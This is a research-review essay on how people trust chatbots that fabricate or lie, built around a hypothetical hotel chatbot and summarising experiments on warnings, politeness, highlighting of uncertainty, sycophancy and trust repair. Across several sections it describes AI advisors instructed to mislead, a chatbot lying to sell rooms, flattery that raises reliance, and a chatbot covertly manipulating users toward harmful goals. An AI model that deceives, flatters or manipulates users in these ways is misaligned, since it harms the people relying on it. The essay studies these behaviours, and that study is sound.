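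The security study had a similar pattern. Five of the six people given bad advice about the screen lock distrusted the advice, because the chatbot told them to turn the lock off and most people know that a work computer should have one. But four of the six given bad advice about antivirus software trusted the advice. The chatbot had told them to run several programs at once in case one missed something, which sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the programs can interfere with each other.

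Being confident in their own answers does not reliably protect people from being misled, though. Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the advisor, but those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

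The students also doubted individual claims without becoming more doubtful of the advisor. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who never saw the correct answers accepted 81% of the advisor's true answers and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. They evidently recognized many of the falsehoods, yet by the fifth conversation they relied on the always-wrong advisor as much as on the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, a guest might see the hotel's pool in the basement, ignore the chatbot's claim that the pool is on the roof, and still believe what the chatbot tells her about cancellation.

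### Following advice that one distrusts

Even people who conclude that a system is unreliable may follow its advice. After the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's advice in real life. The always-right advisor scored 4.1 out of 7 and the always-wrong one 2.5, even though 61% of the students with the always-wrong advisor had just adopted its last answer.

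Lit and colleagues found a wider gap between trust and reliance. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness after each task, and the researchers classed each rating as trust or distrust, using participants' comments and actions to classify the middling ones. Of the classified ratings, 34 of 42 counted as trust when the chatbot gave sound advice, compared with 11 of 28 when it gave bad advice. Yet eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice they received, and four more followed some of it. No participant reported suspecting that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot.

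One participant wrote of the firewall instructions, "I have little confidence in their correctness", but, having no experience with firewalls, followed them anyway. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made of an acquaintance's name and a pet's name.

The set-up made it hard not to follow the chatbot's advice. Participants had no internet access, and the task descriptions told them to base their settings on that advice. Someone at home could have searched for a second opinion. With only 15 participants, the share of people who would follow all of the bad advice could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths. The study is better evidence that people can rely on a chatbot they distrust than of how often they do. A guest with no other way to check the deadline at midnight is in a similar position and may book on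 the chatbot's word without trusting it much.

Students who noticed from the correct answers that the advisor was wrong couldn't tell whether it was incompetent or dishonest. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked them to rate two explanations for the false statements on seven-point scales. For the always-wrong advisor, the students found both about equally likely, rating honest mistakes at 5.7 and instructions to mislead, the true explanation, at 5.9.

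### Warnings and tone

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Nahar and colleagues tested a notice modelled on ChatGPT's by showing it to half of their participants with every answer. It said that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications detected | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant fabrications detected | 48% | 57% |
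| Average accuracy rating, true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average accuracy rating, subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average accuracy rating, blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning helped people spot fabrications without making them suspicious of true answers. This suggests that they read more carefully, since a general loss of trust would have lowered every rating. But the improvement was small. Out of 100 subtle fabrications, people who saw the warning caught about six more than those who didn't, and still missed 68. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but liked and shared those answers about as often as everyone else.

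These participants saw the warning beside each answer, while the warnings about human bullshitters that failed in Petrocelli's experiments came late. The warning was also new to them, and someone who has seen the same line under hundreds of correct answers may no longer read it. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but 89% of the unsure students still adopted the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times.

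Another approach is to change the chatbot's tone. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students 30 difficult quiz questions with four options each. Some students had no help, while others had a simulated chatbot that answered 21 questions correctly and nine falsely, in either a neutral or a polite tone. The researchers prepared the answers with Claude and ChatGPT between December 2023 and January 2024, and made the polite ones by adding phrases such as "with respect".

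Students with the neutral chatbot chose its false answer on 25% of trials, and those with the polite one on 20%. These percentages make sense only as shares of all 30 questions, of which the chatbot answered 21 correctly and nine falsely. On that reading, students accepted about seven and a half of the nine false answers from the neutral chatbot and six from the polite one. The polite group also chose the chatbot's correct answer on 62% of trials and scored 69% on the quiz. If the percentages were separate shares of the 21 correct and nine false answers, that group could have scored at most 67%.

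That benefit is larger than it looks from the raw percentages, but it also means that both groups believed most of the fabrications, even though they learned after every question whether they had got it right. Following the chatbot was usually sensible, since it was right 70% of the time and students without it scored only 39%, but they had trouble telling when not to follow it.

Students reported trusting the two chatbots about equally, rating the neutral one 6.0 out of 10 and the polite one 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pak and colleagues think politeness made students pay more attention, since the polite group found the quiz more mentally demanding.

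The rewording may also have added some doubt. In the example that Pak and colleagues reproduce, the neutral chatbot falsely names an Italian immigrant as the designer of Hearst Castle. The polite version adds that the designer's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which sounds like an invitation to check. The polite version of the true answer contains nothing similar. If the rewording added such phrases to other false answers, the experiment partly tested the effect of hedging as well as politeness.

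### Marking the doubtful phrases

A general warning applies equally to the invented cancellation deadline and to the hotel's correct street address. The chatbot can be more specific by saying that it can't confirm the deadline and giving the rest of its answer without reservation, so that the guest knows which part to check.

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested a visual way of marking doubt in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Participants read a question, an answer and a source text that they were to treat as accurate. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and about half of the answer was wrong. The second used a medical question and a personnel question. The researchers wrote or edited all the answers themselves, so the experiments did not test any particular chatbot.

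All participants first saw the plain answer, then the same answer with its phrases coloured on a scale from red, for those that probably contradicted the source, to green, for those that matched it. Other versions coloured single words, marked only the doubtful parts or added numerical scores. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Plain answer | Every phrase coloured |
|---|---|---|
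| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 |

Participants trusted the system more when it pointed out its own errors, and preferred this version to the others, although the answer was as wrong as before. Answers were significantly easier to check only in the first experiment, and some of the more cluttered versions made checking harder in the second.

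The average combines two opposite reactions. Most participants had already judged the plain answer inaccurate, which was easy to do with the source beside it. Their trust started low and rose once they saw that the colours flagged the errors. The 30 people who had thought the plain answer fairly accurate started with high trust and lost some of it. Do and colleagues see this as a sign that the colours bring trust closer to what the system deserves.

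That is plausible, but part of it has another possible explanation. People who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. Because the plain answer always came first, the experiments can't separate this drift from the effect of the colours. Having one group rate the plain answer twice would have measured the drift.

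Admitting doubt probably raises trust among people who already know that the answer contains errors, and lowers it among those who had believed everything. Most chatbot users are in the second group, since they have no source text to compare with the answer. A company that adds markers of doubt to its chatbot's answers should expect some users to trust the chatbot less, often with good reason.

Do and colleagues didn't measure whether the markers improve decisions, and nobody in their experiments had to act on the answer. The nearest evidence is from Nahar and colleagues, whose warning made people somewhat better at rejecting false answers without making them less willing to accept true ones. A marker on the doubtful phrase should help more than a general warning because it carries more information, but only if the marker is accurate. The markers in the IBM experiments were accurate because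 the researchers knew which statements were wrong and set the scores to match.

The hotel would find that harder. A score that compares the answer with the chatbot's records would catch the sales lie, because the record lists Thursday. It would have nothing to compare with the invented deadline, so the hotel would have to decide to treat claims without a record as doubtful. The score would also colour the outdated date green, because "Friday" matches the record, and this would give the guest more reason to believe a false date.

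Verbal hedges also differ from colour coding because they come with no scale or key. If a chatbot writes "I'm not certain, but I think it's Friday", the guest may read the hedge as politeness. To find out what such wording does, researchers would have to give people the same true and false answers with and without the hedge, then record both their trust and their choices. A useful hedge would increase rejection of false answers more than rejection of true ones.

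### Answers that please

People may also rate an answer highly because they enjoyed it. In 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues published a paper in *Science* on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users or affirm what they already believe. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, which the researchers preregistered by filing their plans before collecting data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, they argue that such chatbots can reinforce flawed reasoning and reduce accountability. They conclude in the paper's title that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence".

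The dependence matters most here because if people return to a chatbot that agrees with them, even though its agreement makes their judgment worse, they are rewarding it for something other than accuracy. This evidence bears only indirectly on fabrication, since a chatbot can't look up whether someone behaved well in a quarrel the way it can look up a cancellation date.

Jones and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to label the AI advisor's tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the advisor flattered participants, their odds of adopting its answer to a factual question were about 1.8 times as high, after adjusting for its other tactics and how sure they had been. Flattery in the advisor's opening message was even more strongly linked to adoption, which makes it less likely that the advisor was just flattering people it had already persuaded.

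This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Flattery also doesn't fully explain the advisor's success, because a model can flatter less and still give confident explanations. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 was still very persuasive.

Users' preferences can affect later models too, because developers train models on answers that people like. Nahar and colleagues found that participants clicked "like" on 71% of true answers, 52% of subtle fabrications and 34% of blatant ones. They see this as encouraging because true answers got the most likes. A model trained on these clicks would learn to give a true answer rather than a fabrication whenever it could produce either.

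In the case of the invented deadline, the model has no record of the date, so it can only give a plausible one or admit that it doesn't know. The experiment included no such admissions. If fewer than 52% of users liked an honest "I can't confirm that", the clicks would favour the fabrication. We would expect this if DeVilling is right that raters mark down admitted ignorance, but we can't confirm it from these data.

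### What a trust rating measures

Trust ratings fall when people know about an advisor's errors. Students who saw the correct answers rated the always-wrong advisor far below the always-right one. A developer who sees ratings fall that sharply has good reason to look for a fault.

High ratings are much weaker evidence of honesty. In the experiment without correct answers, students rated the always-right advisor 4.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The students did sense that the always-right advisor had made fewer false statements. But if honest and dishonest systems receive similar scores, those scores are nearly worthless as evidence of honesty.

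A single trust question also mixes performance trust with moral trust. Asking about the two separately would show what users suspect, but not whether they are right, as the students' uncertainty about the always-wrong advisor illustrates. Developers have to test the system itself to find that out.

Ratings can rise for opposite reasons. The IBM employees gave higher ratings to a system that exposed its errors, which is a form of honesty. If flattery also raises ratings, a developer who looks only at the average can't tell whether honesty or flattery raised it. Recording how much people rely on true and false answers would help separate the two, because open uncertainty should mainly reduce reliance on the false ones.

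It also matters when people are asked to rate a machine. Guests who rate a hotel's chatbot just after booking have not yet tried to cancel, so they may not know if it gave them the wrong cancellation deadline. Some will know the real deadline if the hotel asks them again after their stay.

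## Trust after a discovered lie compared with trust after a mistake

A guest who tries to cancel on Friday and loses her money learns that the chatbot was wrong. The hotel might then tell her that a record was out of date, or a newspaper might report that the chatbot gave hesitant customers a later deadline than the real one because this sold more rooms. Her loss is the same either way, but the two explanations give her different reasons to avoid the chatbot. Psychologists have compared such explanations by keeping the failure the same and changing only its cause, first with human wrongdoers and later with robots.

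### An accountant accused of misfiling a tax return

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter brought up an accusation from the applicant's last job, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of competence, while others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

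Nobody in the video knew whether the accusation was true. In a second experiment, another 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives their average ratings out of 7 for her integrity and for how likely they were to hire her.

| Accusation and reply | Integrity, guilt unknown | Hiring, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt proven | Hiring, guilt proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
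| Didn't know the rules, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Didn't know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Did it on purpose, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Did it on purpose, denied it | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When students did not know whether the accused woman was guilty, an apology worked better than a denial if she was accused of misfiling through ignorance, but a denial worked better if she was accused of doing it deliberately. In a pilot study, other students who had heard no accusation rated her integrity at a little over 5. Apologising for ignorance brought the rating back to about that level, but apologising for a deliberate act left it at 2.73.

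Denying a deliberate act no longer helped the applicant once she was proven guilty. The students then rated her integrity about equally low whether she had apologised or lied, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied. They were almost as willing to hire a proven cheat who had apologised as someone who had apologised for not knowing the rules, perhaps because they thought the cheat was more competent (5.78 compared with 4.30).

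A false denial also greatly lowered integrity ratings when the applicant had only made a mistake. The applicant who hadn't known the rules, denied it and was found guilty scored 2.62 for integrity, no better than one who had misfiled the return on purpose. The ruling itself may have contributed, because it used the word "malfeasance" even when she was accused only of ignorance. But students who read the same ruling after an apology still rated her integrity at 4.60, so the false denial probably explains most of the low score.

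Fuoli et al. note that later experiments on trust between people have consistently found the same advantage for denial after accusations of deliberate abuse. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two laboratory studies that silence was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Silence combines the weakness of an apology, which doesn't dispel the suspicion of guilt, with that of a denial, which gives no sign that the accused will do better.

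### Why one dishonest act is so damaging

Kim and colleagues explain the results by people's beliefs about how good and bad performers can behave. People accept that someone very skilled can have a bad day, so they treat a single failure as weak evidence of low skill. But they expect an honest person to be honest even when cheating would be profitable, and they know that a dishonest person often behaves honestly because there is nothing to gain by cheating. A single theft is therefore enough for them to see someone as a thief, and months of not stealing do little to change that.

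This can be a reasonable way to learn from evidence. The odds that someone is dishonest, after one lie, should be

old odds × (chance that a dishonest person lies) / (chance that an honest person lies)

Suppose a guest thinks there is a 10% chance that a hotel clerk is dishonest. Assume that dishonest clerks lie in 30% of sales and honest ones in 1%. Catching the clerk in one lie should raise her suspicion from 10% to 77%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is incompetent. Assume that incompetent clerks get a date wrong 40% of the time and competent ones 10%. One wrong date should raise that suspicion only to 31%. Four correct dates in a row would then bring her suspicion of incompetence back below 10%, but she would need to see ten honest sales in a row before her suspicion of dishonesty fell that low.

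These figures are invented, and the argument fits a chatbot less neatly than a clerk. A clerk who lies once may have been under unusual pressure, while a chatbot whose training favours sales will tend to lie whenever the same conditions come up. The guest should therefore be able to infer even more from one proven lie by a chatbot. But developers can retrain a chatbot in a way that nobody can retrain a clerk's character. If the guest believes the company's claim that an update fixed the problem, the old lie would be weak evidence about the new version.

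### Robots that let their partners down

*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned search task to test whether people distinguish between a robot that performs badly and one that acts selfishly. The human partner would lose the same amount in either case. In the version the group published in 2024, the robot either had nothing to add to the team's score or kept what it had found for itself. People lost more trust in the selfish robot.

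*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) also tested ways to repair trust. In an online game, a robot repeatedly failed its human partner through either mistakes or moral violations, then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. Moral violations did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness to collaborate and making people less uncomfortable with the robot.

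Compensation may restore trust because it costs money, unlike an apology. It also makes up for part of the loss, so people may be responding to the benefit and not to a change in the robot's character. If a chatbot gives a hotel guest the wrong date, any refund would come from the hotel, so it is unclear whether the refund would restore her trust in the chatbot or only in the hotel.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, found that failures of integrity mainly hurt moral trust and failures of competence mainly hurt performance trust. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. People who are generally quick to trust were more receptive to apologies.

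This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose applicant gained from denying a deliberate act. The results may differ because the students had only hearsay against her, while people working with a robot often see what it did. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested what happens when a denial contradicts what people have just seen.

In one study, 82 people played a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship, then used it in the third round. It exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

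Players got a power-up of their own in the next round. They could use it to freeze Echo in return or to destroy all the asteroids on the screen. Destroying the asteroids earned more points on average (90 compared with 58), so retaliating usually meant giving up points.

| Echo's exclamation | Retaliated after an apology | Retaliated after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Gloating | 30% | 60% |

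Denial made matters worse in both cases, especially when Echo had just gloated. The players' trust ratings after the game were a little closer to the results of Kim and colleagues. After the supposed slip, trust was 3.54 out of 7 with an apology and 2.73 with a denial. After the gloating, trust was slightly higher with a denial, but the difference could easily be chance. The anger also passed quickly, as the players' later choices of power-up no longer depended on whether Echo had gloated.

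Players who were told that Echo had pressed the wrong button, and then heard an apology, still rated the statement that it had lied to them at 5.05 out of 7. Sebo and colleagues suggest that this was because Echo had broken a promise. A hotel may have a similar problem if its chatbot says "I guarantee you can cancel until Friday" and is wrong, even if the cause is only an outdated record.

The guest is somewhere between the student managers and Echo's opponents. She may have a transcript that proves the chatbot said "Friday", so the hotel can't credibly deny that. But she can't see why the chatbot gave the false date, and the hotel can still deny that it was deliberate.

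### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

A machine can lose moral trust without lying or acting selfishly. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a partner through two simulated military missions. The partner, who was supposed to detect explosives, appeared as a human soldier to half of the students and as a four-legged robot to the other half. A researcher controlled both.

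During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead but did no harm. In one mission, the partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was "too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger.

The students rated the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it cared about their interests) from 1 to 5. They gave these ratings before the explosion, just after it and after the explanation.

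| | Error: before | Error: after explosion | Error: after explanation | Choice: before | Choice: after explosion | Choice: after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Explaining the error raised all three ratings and returned benevolence and integrity to about their starting levels. Explaining the choice raised only the ability rating, and benevolence fell below its level after the explosion. The ratings changed in much the same way for the human and the robot.

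Kox and colleagues expected the partner's ability rating to stay low after it admitted its sensor was weak. The rating didn't stay low, and some students' comments suggest this was because they saw the partner and its sensor as separate and blamed the sensor. A chatbot's user could similarly blame the database and keep trusting the chatbot. That would be sensible when the database's record was outdated, but not when the chatbot invented the date.

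The two explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner said "I failed" when it explained the error, which sounds like an apology, but it showed no regret when it explained its choice to put speed first. A partner who said that choice was wrong might have recovered more trust. The study was also too small to rule out a small or moderate difference between the human and the robot, and both were characters on a screen.

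The partner that chose the fast route was honest about its reasons and was trying to help the mission. The chatbot lied to make a sale, so people would probably lose at least as much moral trust in it if the hotel explained the lie honestly. But that loss may have less effect on what people do. Students liked the partner less after it explained its choice, yet their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

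### Lies that pass for system errors

In the experiments so far, people usually learned whether a failure was deliberate. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard studied what happens when a robot has lied but people may not realise it. Participants rushed a friend to hospital in a driving simulation. A robotic assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned there had been no police.

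The assistant then gave one of several replies, including admissions of deception, with or without an explanation, and a bare "I'm sorry". None restored trust completely, but the bare apology restored the most. Rogers and his colleagues think this is because people assume that false information from a robot is a system error unless the robot admits to lying.

The replies therefore differed in how much information they contained as well as in how the robot apologised. Someone who hears "I'm sorry that I deceived you" learns that the robot deceived her, which she may not have suspected. If she then trusts the robot less than someone who heard only "I'm sorry", the reason may be that she has a more accurate idea of what it did, so the difference doesn't show that honesty is a poor way to apologise.

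This creates an ethical problem, because the response that raises trust ratings most may also keep people misinformed. A hotel that knows its chatbot lied to make a sale could say "Sorry about the mix-up" and let the guest assume that a record was out of date. The wording might be defensible, but the apology would deceive the guest again to hide the first lie. Sebo and colleagues warn against this kind of repair, including passing off a choice as a mistake, because it misleads people about what the robot can do and what it is trying to do.

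Denying fault can also preserve trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a statistical model of people's trust in a delivery robot, in which trust is either high or low and may change after each delivery. After a failed delivery, a person with high trust kept it 88% of the time if the robot denied fault, 83% if it gave a short explanation, and 74% if it gave a long one. The researchers nevertheless advise against denial if it is deceptive or shifts blame from a robot that was at fault.

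The hiring ratings from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a false denial would pay off. Let *e* be the chance that the truth comes out. An applicant who is guilty of deliberate misfiling can expect these ratings:

if she denies it: 4.45(1 − *e*) + 2.82*e*

if she apologises: 3.57(1 − *e*) + 4.07*e*

Denial gives the better result if *e* is below about 41%. The calculation combines two experiments with different students, and a company caught lying could face lawsuits and bad publicity as well as lower ratings. But a guest can't inspect the hotel's records or the chatbot's training, so her chance of discovering a lie by herself is probably well below 41%. Good intentions aside, a company has little reason to admit to a lie unless someone else can check.

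### Revealing a manipulative adviser

In an experiment published in October 2026, an outside source, rather than the chatbot itself, disclosed the deception. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic of their choice. The team, which includes Rogers, had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful goal without revealing that goal. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

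About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open these replies to see the manipulative phrase, how the tactic might be influencing them and which hidden aim it might serve.

Everyone rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, and those with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The disclosures also changed what people thought of the chatbot.

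| Rating of the chatbot or its advice | How much lower with disclosures (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.85 |
| Good intentions | 0.84 |
| Reliable | 0.78 |
| Capable | 0.52 |
| Plan to act on the advice | 0.52 |

The chatbot lost more moral trust than performance trust, as we would expect after a discovered deception, but people also thought it much less capable. In the pilot study by Kim and colleagues, the accusation of deliberate misfiling also lowered the applicant's competence rating, from 5.57 to 3.68. People may reason that a source with bad intentions gives bad advice, whatever its abilities.

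The disclosures changed people's moral judgments more than their plans. Afterward, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and carried on without any resistance in about 40%. The hotel guest might similarly decide that a chatbot is dishonest but still ask it when breakfast is served, because it has no reason to lie about that.

Everyone learned about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of the study. This lowered ratings of the advice in both groups, but people who had seen the disclosures during the conversation still rated it lower. Petrocelli's group found that warnings about a human bullshitter work better early than late, and the same may be true for a manipulative chatbot. The comparison is not exact, because the people who saw the disclosures during the conversation also saw much more detail about the tactics.

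Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the disclosures. As with the office assistant that sabotaged its colleagues' computers, one system's misconduct seems to have affected people's opinion of others. But nobody in this experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the fall could be due to the final explanation or to answering the same questions twice.

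For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the disclosures made people better at telling honest advice from dishonest advice. Labels on an honest chatbot's replies might have lowered trust just as much. The labels here were accurate because the chatbot had to record its chosen tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers asked a language model to detect the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges rarely exceeded chance, so hotel guests could not yet rely on such a tool to expose a sales lie.

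### How little words repair

Most research on trust repair with robots concerns ordinary mistakes, which should be easier to recover from than lies. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan conducted a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing robots that tried to repair trust with robots that did nothing. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was still, in Esterwood's words, "So small that it's not practically meaningful."

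A small average can hide larger effects that cancel out. When guilt was unknown in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, apologising instead of denying raised the integrity rating by 1.05 points after ignorance and lowered it by 1.66 points after deliberate misfiling. If these effects were averaged, the choice between apology and denial would seem hardly to matter. The Michigan result is good evidence that no one message works everywhere, but weaker evidence that no message works for a particular kind of failure.

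Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, found that how far people credit a robot with a mind also influences how well its apologies and denials work. They assigned 400 people to work with a simulated warehouse robot. In most groups it picked the wrong box three times and then apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or said nothing. The researchers had expected repair to work better on people who credit the robot with feelings and intentions, since an apology means little to someone who thinks the robot can't feel regret.

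Trust is also harder to repair after repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After three mistakes, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. Its apologies made people feel better about the interaction but didn't fully restore their belief that it was reliable. Repair was also less effective when the robot gave information than when it delivered something, which suggests that trust in chatbots may be especially hard to repair.

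Good performance may restore trust more effectively than any message. In the model of the delivery robot, a long explanation after a failure moved someone from low to high trust 10% of the time, compared with 4% for an apology with a promise and 21% for a successful delivery. At that rate, three successful deliveries in a row would give a distrustful person about an even chance of regaining high trust.

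Later good performance does less to restore trust in a chatbot that has lied. Someone waiting for a parcel can see whether it arrives, but a hotel guest can't see whether the chatbot's next answer is honest, and even liars tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. The hotel would have to offer evidence from situations in which a lie would benefit the hotel, such as an independent test of what the chatbot tells hesitant customers.

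### Whether fabrication counts as inability or disregard

None of these experiments included a fabrication. The invented cancellation date could count as a mistake, because the chatbot didn't have the right answer, or as a choice, because it gave a date anyway.

The ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed mostly saw false answers as incompetence, and Banks's participants more often mentioned unintentional falsehood than lying. If the guest sees the invented date in the same way, her moral trust should mostly survive, and an apology and a run of correct answers have a fair chance of winning her back. Her view could change if she learned more about the cause. Consider two explanations the hotel might give:

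- The chatbot found no cancellation terms for your room and produced a likely date.
- We set the chatbot to answer every question, because guests leave the site when it says it doesn't know.

Both explanations could be true of the same answer. The first resembles the weak sensor in the experiment by Kox and colleagues, and the second resembles the decision to take the faster route. If people react as those students did, the first would restore trust in the hotel's good intentions and the second would reduce it further. The hotel would prefer to give the first, even if the guest would learn more from the second about what will happen next time.

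In the second explanation, the company made the choice. This is the main difference between a chatbot and the clerk who never looked up the terms, since the clerk could have checked while the guest was waiting. The chatbot did what its design made likely, so a guest who alleges disregard would more accurately blame whoever decided how the chatbot should handle a missing record. The guest might then lose performance trust in the chatbot and moral trust in the hotel.

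Inability can also become disregard over time. When the chatbot first invents a deadline, the hotel may not know that this can happen. If guests complain for months and the hotel changes nothing, it can no longer accurately call its own conduct a mistake, even though the chatbot's answer was one.

Treating a fabrication as worse than it was would also do damage. Erdal pointed out that an accusation can prompt a chatbot to confess to deception, whatever the real cause. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some students read that the applicant had apologised for deliberate misfiling and then learned that she was innocent. They rated her integrity at 3.39, compared with 5.30 when she had denied it. A chatbot that apologises for lying when it had only filled a gap could likewise lose moral trust for a lie it never told, and the guest would leave with another false belief.

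## What restores trust after a chatbot's fabrication

Some people keep trusting chatbots after learning that they invent things. In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used such systems, 68% said they had come across a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

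These figures don't show exactly what happens when someone catches a fabrication. If they cover all 187 users, about 92 people reported no change in trust, and as many as 60 of those may never have knowingly seen a hallucination. Some of the others lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example. One, who had been using the chatbot to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

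### Trust for some uses only

About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust in the chatbot to what was at stake. One trusted its answers completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only "70-80%" when they had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and shopping but never for important matters outside their own knowledge.

Checking a chatbot's answer becomes more worthwhile as the question becomes more important, even though the chatbot is no less accurate. Suppose that calling the front desk takes $5 worth of a hotel guest's time and that a wrong cancellation deadline would cost her $100. If *e* is the chance that the chatbot is wrong, relying on it saves her $5 and costs her an average of $100*e*, so she should call unless *e* is below 5%. If a wrong breakfast time would cost her only $10, she can rely on the chatbot as long as it is right more than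 half the time. A guest who has caught the chatbot inventing a deadline can therefore sensibly keep asking it about breakfast.

This approach works only if people check the answers that matter. In the survey, 38% said they always checked, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Some people who said they checked everything also admitted using the chatbot's summaries unchecked. Others checked only when an answer looked odd. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as one way to spot fabrications, but intuition would not help much with an invented deadline of "Friday", which looks normal. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people also missed most of the subtle fabrications.

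### Three apologies for three kinds of error

Chatbots readily apologise when a user points out a mistake. The experiment in *Who's Sorry Now* tested which apologies people prefer. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot lets down a user called Alice. It gets the time of her reservation wrong, suggests nursing or teaching because she is female, or cites a journal article that doesn't exist. Participants then chose between two apologies at a time:

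- A rote apology said only "I'm sorry."
- An empathic apology acknowledged the effect on Alice, such as the time she had wasted on a false reference.
- An explanatory apology gave a cause for the error.

| Error | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Preferred apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time (factual error) | It hadn't accounted for the time zone | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
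| Gendered career advice (bias) | Its training data contained stereotypes | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
| Invented article (fabrication) | It generates text from patterns without checking it in real time | No clear preference |

The explanatory apology ranked first for the fabrication too, but none of the differences was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

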